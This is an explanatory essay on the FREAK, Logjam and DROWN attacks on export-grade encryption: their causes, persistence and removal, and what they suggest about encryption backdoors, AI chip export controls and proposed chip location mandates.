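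The attack takes about 27,000 connections and less than a minute on one processor core. Most browsers wait up to a minute for a handshake, so a man-in-the-middle can use it on a live connection. The attacker impersonates the server and chooses RSA key exchange, even if the real server prefers Diffie-Hellman. Only about one connection in 100 is suitable, so the attacker uses a script to make the browser connect repeatedly.

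In the scan, 26% of HTTPS servers shared a key with a server that had the bug. A website with its own key can still be impersonated if the vulnerable server has a trusted certificate that also covers the website's name, because a browser will accept either certificate. With these cases included, 22% of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates were open to impersonation.

OpenSSL's developers had fixed the bug by accident in March 2015, when they rewrote that part of the code. OpenSSL (2016) reported that over 4 million HTTPS servers were still unpatched almost a year later.

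DROWN can also forge signatures, since signing with RSA is the same calculation as decrypting. This mattered for QUIC, a protocol Google was developing as a faster alternative to TLS. A QUIC server signed a configuration message that browsers could accept for a long time, so an attacker who forged one could keep impersonating the server. Aviram and colleagues estimated that a forgery would cost $9.5 million in rented computing without the OpenSSL bug, but would take very little computation with it. Google restricted QUIC to approved servers and planned to change the protocol.

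### Why the weak options stayed

After January 2000 most vendors could export strong encryption, but they could not replace the export browsers already in use, so websites kept the weak suites for those visitors. Keeping them did no visible harm. Old software still slows the adoption of newer protocols. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) attributes the incomplete adoption of TLS 1.3 mainly to support for end-of-life operating systems.

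Mail administrators had another reason to keep old options. If two mail servers cannot agree on encryption, they normally send the message unencrypted, so administrators enabled as many protocols and ciphers as possible. Aviram and colleagues say in their conference slides that the common view before DROWN was that SSLv2 was better than plaintext. That was reasonable for one message between two old mail servers, but supporting SSLv2 could also expose a website that used the same key.

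Security specialists also believed that an option was harmless if no modern browser requested it. David Wagner and Bruce Schneier wrote in 1996 that their attacks on SSLv2 would stop mattering once servers no longer accepted it. Twenty years later, 6 million HTTPS servers still accepted SSLv2. CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reports that professionals had not seen this as a threat because modern browsers would not use the protocol. In all three attacks, however, the attacker asks the server for the weak option.

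Many administrators never chose the weak options but ran their software with its default settings. Version 2.2 of the Apache web server enabled SSLv2 by default, and so did early versions of its competitor nginx. Apache also still supported export Diffie-Hellman, which needed a prime. In 2005, five years after the US had lifted its general limits on key length, Apache added the 512-bit prime that made Logjam so easy to carry out.

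Administrators also copy old settings from each other. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026) examined 3,603 server configurations that listed their ciphers explicitly and found at least one weak cipher in 37.6% of them. It counts RC4, triple DES and others as weak, as well as export suites, and attributes their presence to copying from outdated sources. Some of these entries probably have no effect, because current libraries no longer contain the ciphers they name.

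The last cause was code that still worked after developers thought they had switched it off. In 2010 OpenSSL's developers tried to disable SSLv2 by removing its cipher suites from the default list. They left the protocol enabled, expecting connections to fail if the server offered no suites. But OpenSSL did not check that the client had picked a suite from the server's list. An attacker could name any SSLv2 suite, including an export one, and the server would use it.

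Some servers listed no SSLv2 ciphers but still accepted them. An ordinary SSLv2 client would have had no cipher to choose, so the protocol looked disabled. Aviram and colleagues detected these servers by setting their scanner to ignore the list. A server could still be vulnerable to DROWN even if its administrator had turned off export ciphers.

FREAK also relied on leftover code in browsers that no longer offered export suites. The 2026 study of Wi-Fi calling found a similar fault in phones with one major manufacturer's chips, where an attacker could make the phones use weak key-exchange methods. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* recommends deleting unsupported methods from the code as well as from the list a device offers.

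### How the weak options were removed

Standards bodies had begun to withdraw the weak options years before the attacks, but each change left a way for them to survive:

| Date | Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The TLS 1.1 standard forbids export suites in TLS 1.1 connections | Browsers may still offer them to older servers |
| 2008 | The TLS 1.2 standard leaves export suites off its list | Servers can still use them with TLS 1.0 |
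| March 2011 | The Internet Engineering Task Force prohibits SSLv2 | Existing servers keep running it |
| March 2015 | OpenSSL drops export suites from its default list | Servers with their own lists can keep them |
| May to September 2015 | Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome start to reject Diffie-Hellman primes shorter than about 1,024 bits | Browsers still accept 1,024-bit primes |
| January 2016 | OpenSSL fixes the bug that let clients pick disabled SSLv2 suites | SSLv2 remains available |
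| March 2016 | OpenSSL blocks the configurations that DROWN needs | Servers must install the update |
| August 2016 | OpenSSL 1.1.0 deletes SSLv2 and the export suites from its code | Older versions stay in use |
| August 2018 | TLS 1.3 removes RSA key exchange and signs the whole handshake | Most servers also keep TLS 1.2 |

The early standards had little effect on software already in use. Five years after the ban on SSLv2, a sixth of HTTPS servers still accepted it. Aviram and colleagues observed that vendors gave up compatibility only after someone demonstrated a practical attack. The 2015 and 2016 attacks prompted browser makers and OpenSSL to act within months.

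SSLv2 was harder to remove than export suites. David Adrian, who worked on both Logjam and DROWN, told Threatpost that administrators could fix FREAK and Logjam by changing a list of ciphers. To fix DROWN, they might have to find an old program on another server, perhaps in another country.

TLS 1.3 fixes the handshake weakness that FREAK and Logjam exploited. The server signs a digest of the messages so far, including the browser's list of cipher suites. If an attacker changes the list, the signature no longer matches what the browser sent. The attacker would have to forge a signature made with the server's long-term key, and breaking a short temporary key does not make that possible. Servers must also use one of a few standard Diffie-Hellman groups instead of choosing their own primes, and the shortest prime among these has 2,048 bits. An attacker could in principle still reuse one precomputation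 against every server that shares a prime, but the precomputation for a prime of this size is far from feasible.

An attacker could still try to make both sides fall back to TLS 1.2, where the signature does not cover the cipher list. TLS 1.3 therefore requires a server that supports it to end its random number with a fixed eight-byte marker when it receives a request for an older version. A browser that had asked for TLS 1.3 closes the connection if it finds the marker.

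In a Diffie-Hellman handshake the attacker cannot remove the marker, because the server signs the random number that contains it. With RSA key exchange the server signs nothing, so an attacker who can decrypt the secret in time, as in the one-minute variant of DROWN, can remove the marker and forge the Finished message. Browsers and servers avoid this by refusing RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 as well. Shared keys also remain a risk. Tibor Jager and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a padding oracle on an older server to attack a draft of TLS 1.3 if both used the same certificate.

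### What is still in use

*SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday* (Kopriva, 2025) counted nearly 423,000 internet addresses that still supported SSLv2 in February 2025. More than half of them were in the United States, Kazakhstan and Tunisia. Among web servers alone, the number fell from over 320,000 in January to about 145,000 in December, according to Kopriva's *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*. These figures come from the search engine Shodan and are approximate.

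Kopriva's *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* reports that Shodan found between 124 and 166 million web servers during 2024, so 145,000 would be about 0.1%. The share was 17% in 2016, though the DROWN team used a different scanner. Kopriva worries mainly that a machine old enough to support SSLv2 probably has many other unpatched flaws.

Figures for export suites are older or less specific. Adrian told Threatpost in 2016 that about 1% of servers still supported export Diffie-Hellman. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested popular sites for export suites but gives a combined figure for all deprecated suites. Among sites whose hosting company manages their encryption, 73.6% of those that had adopted post-quantum key exchange offered at least one deprecated suite, compared with 49.9% of those that had not. The rate was higher because large hosting companies add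 new methods while keeping old ones for compatibility.

Few connections now use the old TLS versions. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) connected to 819,002 popular sites, of which 576,464 used TLS 1.3 and only 106 used TLS 1.0. But Helme's test offered modern versions, so it doesn't show how many sites would still accept an old one. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues specifically requested the old versions, 18% of the post-quantum sites run by hosting companies accepted TLS 1.0 or 1.1.

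## What the attacks show about encryption backdoors, AI export controls and chip mandates

Critics of government controls on technology cite the three attacks as evidence that mandated weakness does lasting harm. Their argument has four premises:

1. The export rules caused software makers to create the weak options.
2. The weak options outlived the rules.
3. They exposed people whom the rules never targeted, including US government agencies.
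4. A new mandate would share the features that caused this harm.

When the press reported FREAK, American and European politicians were calling for ways to read encrypted messages. Matthew Green responded the same day in *Attack of the week* that encryption systems were already so complex that ordinary problems pushed them to breaking point, which left "no room for new backdoors".

Four months later, 15 computer scientists and security experts, including Green and Whitfield Diffie, made a longer case against exceptional access, a mandated way for authorities to read encrypted data. Their paper, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), attributes recent flaws in TLS to the old export rules, but only in one paragraph, which names neither FREAK nor Logjam. Most of its evidence comes from elsewhere.

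David Adrian, who worked on Logjam and DROWN, drew policy lessons from all three attacks in a 2016 conference talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. He argued that regulations on cryptography have lasting effects and that governments cannot assign encryption by nationality, because internet traffic crosses borders. He also conceded that export-grade cryptography "is not the same as a backdoor".

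### Did the export rules cause the harm?

A reader of Green's post objected that programming mistakes were mostly to blame for FREAK. Browsers accepted a key they should have refused, and servers reused that key for too long. One could make a similar objection about Logjam, which exploited a flaw in what the server signs, and DROWN, which used a protocol that administrators should have switched off years earlier. Software also has flaws that no mandate caused. Heartbleed, for example, came from a missing length check and, according to Abelson and colleagues, left 17% of websites open to data theft.

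But the mistakes would have done much less damage without the export options. The FREAK bug was dangerous because servers signed 512-bit export keys, and Logjam worked against most of its targets because they supported export Diffie-Hellman. The general version of DROWN needed an export cipher with a 40-bit secret. Its one-minute variant worked with full-strength ciphers, but it exploited a field that SSLv2 had only because export ciphers sent part of the key unencrypted.

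The export rules also made mistakes more likely, since the FREAK bug arose from combining export suites with ordinary ones. Most of the danger would not have existed without the rules, but vendors also chose to put both strengths of encryption in one protocol, and programmers made the errors.

The weak options outlived the export rules, though website operators could have removed them earlier. One week after the FREAK announcement, the share of trusted HTTPS sites supporting export RSA had fallen from 36.7% to 6.5%, according to Adrian, and a year later it was 1.8%. Most of the sites belonged to content distribution networks, which could change a setting for many customers at once. DROWN was harder to fix, and the share of all HTTPS servers vulnerable to it fell only from 33% to 28% in the first 25 days.

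### Exposure and actual attacks

The NSA, White House and tax authority sites supported export RSA, as did the FBI's page for reporting tips. This was embarrassing but did not expose the agencies' secrets. The NSA's public website ran on Akamai's servers, and Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) notes that altering the site gave the researchers no access to the agency's own network.

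Ordinary users were exposed too. University of Michigan researchers, including Adrian, ran a web page that tested visitors' browsers, and 18% of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable ones. The sample was biased, because people who visit such a page are not typical and browser makers were already releasing patches. About 15,600 of the vulnerable page loads came from Firefox, which did not have the bug. Adrian attributes these to programs that weakened the browser's security by decrypting a user's traffic to inspect it and then encrypting it again. The team confirmed that Avast's antivirus software behaved this way.

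There is no documented case of criminals or governments using FREAK, Logjam or DROWN against real victims, so the documented harm consists of the exposure to attack and the cost of repairs. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK a poor tool for ordinary criminals, who would have to get between the victim and the server, but a cheap and useful one for state intelligence agencies. An eavesdropper who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on the victim's computer, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks happened.

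### Encryption backdoors

The best-known earlier attempt at exceptional access was the Clipper chip, the US government's telephone-encryption device of 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's secret key, and a checksum. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the secret key and decrypt the call.

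In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a caller could defeat this system. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so after about 65,000 attempts a caller could find a fake block of data that the other chip would accept. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not recover its key. The flaw let users escape surveillance but did not let strangers read their calls. Few people bought the device, and by 2000 the government had given up its wider campaign for key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys.

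Defenders of exceptional access say their proposals rely on guarded keys rather than short ones. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, asked for a "front door" that companies would design from the start and police would use under court orders. In one common proposal, a messaging app encrypts the key for each message twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent. The agent's key can be long enough that nobody could break it for $104, as Nadia Heninger did with the export keys.

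Abelson and colleagues reply that the access itself is the weakness, however long the key is. They give several reasons:

- Modern systems use a new key for each session and then delete it, which is called forward secrecy. If someone steals a server's long-term key, old messages stay safe. An escrow key has to open old messages, so a thief who gets it can read them too.
- Modern ciphers use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone who gets that key from the escrow agent can forge messages as well as read them.
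- Police want quick access, which makes it impractical to keep the escrow key offline or split it among several holders, as engineers normally would with something so valuable.
- Many governments would demand access, and no obvious agent exists that both the United States and China would trust.

A backdoor key can also become too short to be secure, even if it is kept secret. According to a commenter on Green's post, Lotus used a single 768-bit RSA key to protect the 24 bits of each message's key that its export software revealed to the US government. Researchers have since factored longer numbers, and anyone who factored this one could recover those 24 bits and would have to guess only the other 40 for each message.

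Wiretapping systems are closer precedents than FREAK, and real attackers got into some of them. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone used the lawful-interception features of a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister. A software upgrade had added the features, but Vodafone had not bought them and so lacked the auditing tools that might have revealed their use. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the tapping of some 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Abelson and colleagues also report that the NSA found security problems in every wiretap-compliant switch it tested.

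Exceptional access shares some features with the export rules. It adds a second route through software that is already hard to write correctly, and police use that route in secret, which makes it harder to test. Its effects could also outlast the law. Even after a company removed the escrow function, anyone who had recorded old messages could read them by stealing the escrow key. But someone with a modest computing budget can break a 512-bit key, not a long escrow key. The export episode is therefore better evidence about complexity and persistence than about whether an agency can guard a key.

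People also disagree about how much police would lose without access. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. Abelson and colleagues say this did not happen and that police surveillance had greatly improved by 2015. Comey worried that investigators with a valid court order could still be unable to read the evidence.

The dispute continued in February 2016, when a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

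In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud storage that keeps the encryption keys only on the user's devices. The order covered customers worldwide. In February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

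Apple's withdrawal left British customers with weaker protection than customers elsewhere, much like foreign users of Netscape in the 1990s. It did not weaken anyone else's backups, but the original order would have put customers worldwide at risk, because Apple would have needed a way to read data that its systems were designed to keep it from reading.

### AI export controls

US controls on AI chips have led to slower products for export, which at first seem similar to 40-bit encryption. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for China to comply with American limits. It performs about a seventh as many calculations per second as the H100, on which it is based. According to CPO Magazine, the Trump administration at first called H20 sales a "loophole", then allowed them in July 2025 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for them. The administration later allowed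 sales of the faster H200 as well (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

FREAK and Logjam worked by interfering with the negotiation between a browser and a server. There is no such negotiation between an American data centre and an H20 in Shanghai, so the slower chip does not weaken the faster ones. If the US government abolished its limits on chip exports, the H20s already in use would remain slow, but they would not help anyone break into other chips.

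Other controls deny access altogether. In March 2026, US rules barred the sale of Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, to China. A ban on selling a chip, or on providing an AI model to foreign users, may be costly or unfair, but it does not put a weak version into anyone's software.

Critics of AI export controls sometimes cite the 1990s to make a different argument, that controls fail to contain technology. Green made this point about encryption in a footnote. Foreign users could easily get around the checks on Netscape's download site, and some American companies hired programmers abroad because strong encryption was easier to import than export. Whether controls contain technology is a separate question from whether they leave security flaws behind. FREAK would have been just as dangerous if the controls had kept every strong browser inside the United States.

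The evidence on containment is mixed. The National Research Council found that the 1990s controls slowed the adoption of encryption in office software, which suggests that they gave intelligence agencies some of the time they wanted.

Chips should be easier to contain than software, because smugglers have to move each one physically while anyone can copy a program, but smuggling is still substantial. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months, and a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

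FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tighter export controls, argues that the existing ones nevertheless hold China back. It quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei and expected the gap to reach 17 times by 2027. It also says that founders of Chinese technology companies have named limited access to computing power as their main constraint. The chip figures do not show how much of the gap the controls caused, but the founders' complaints suggest that the controls have had some effect.

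### Chip mandates

A chip mandate legally requires AI chips to carry a control function, such as location verification. It resembles the 1990s export rules more than a slower chip does, because it can add a function to products that otherwise work normally.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to detect smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Chow reports that in July senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating the bill in mid-November.

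*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose the method, and on-site audits would qualify without adding anything to the chip. Rehman objects, however, that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which could give smugglers time to hide the evidence.

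The most demanding method is to have the chip answer pings from a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore and could not answer a server there in under 30 milliseconds. Delaying its reply could only make it seem farther away.

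The server also has to know which chip is answering, so the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract this key. A smuggler could then put the key in a computer in Singapore and send the chip to Beijing. Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware, and their method was up to 100% accurate in small tests.

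A stolen location key would help a smuggler deceive the US government but would not let them read or control computations on other people's chips, so a failed location check resembles the Clipper flaw more than FREAK. The program that answers the pings could still contain bugs, and if it accepts messages from the internet, an attacker might use them to break into the system.

Nvidia argued against mandatory controls built into chips in August 2025. China had accused the company of putting backdoors in its H20 chip, and some American policymakers wanted the power to disable chips remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such functions "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts optional software that customers control, but describes a hardware kill switch as a permanent flaw.

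Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as its historical example and does not mention FREAK, Logjam or DROWN. Clipper resembles a kill switch more closely than export-grade cryptography does, because it was hardware with a function for the government's use. But the government abandoned Clipper before many people depended on it, so the three attacks are better evidence of what happens when a mandated function stays in widespread use for 20 years, although they involved software.

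Supporters of the bill reply that checking a chip's location does not require the power to switch it off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It would not stop a company from adding such a mechanism voluntarily or Congress from requiring one later.

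Nvidia has since built its own location software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that customers can choose to install the software, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that, according to Nvidia, the servers only receive data and cannot send commands to the chip. This supports the view that chips can be tracked without being remotely controlled, although smugglers can decline to install the software.

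Whether a mandate would repeat the history of export ciphers depends on what an attacker could do with the added function and whether anyone could remove it:

| Design | What an attacker could gain | Removal after the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| Export cipher suites | Reading and changing other people's connections | Possible by update, but slow without a known attack |
| Key escrow | Reading every message the stolen key opens | Possible by update, but recorded messages stay exposed |
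| Slower export chip | Nothing | Unnecessary for security |
| On-site audits | Nothing on the chip itself | Inspectors stop visiting |
| Location software | A false location, or a way in through a bug | Owners uninstall it |
| Location key in hardware | A false location for a smuggled chip | The key stays, but servers can stop using it |
| Licence needed to run a chip | Possibly the power to disable many chips | Difficult if the check is in the hardware |

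The licence in the last row is part of a stricter law that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans for 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could implement the current bill's tracking, which their industry association had called "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

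A chip that runs only with a valid licence effectively has a kill switch, even if its designers call it a licence check. An attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to disable chips in hospitals and data centres that had never broken an export rule. Even if Congress later repealed the law, someone would still have to keep licensing chips with the check built into their circuits, or issue an update that disabled the check.
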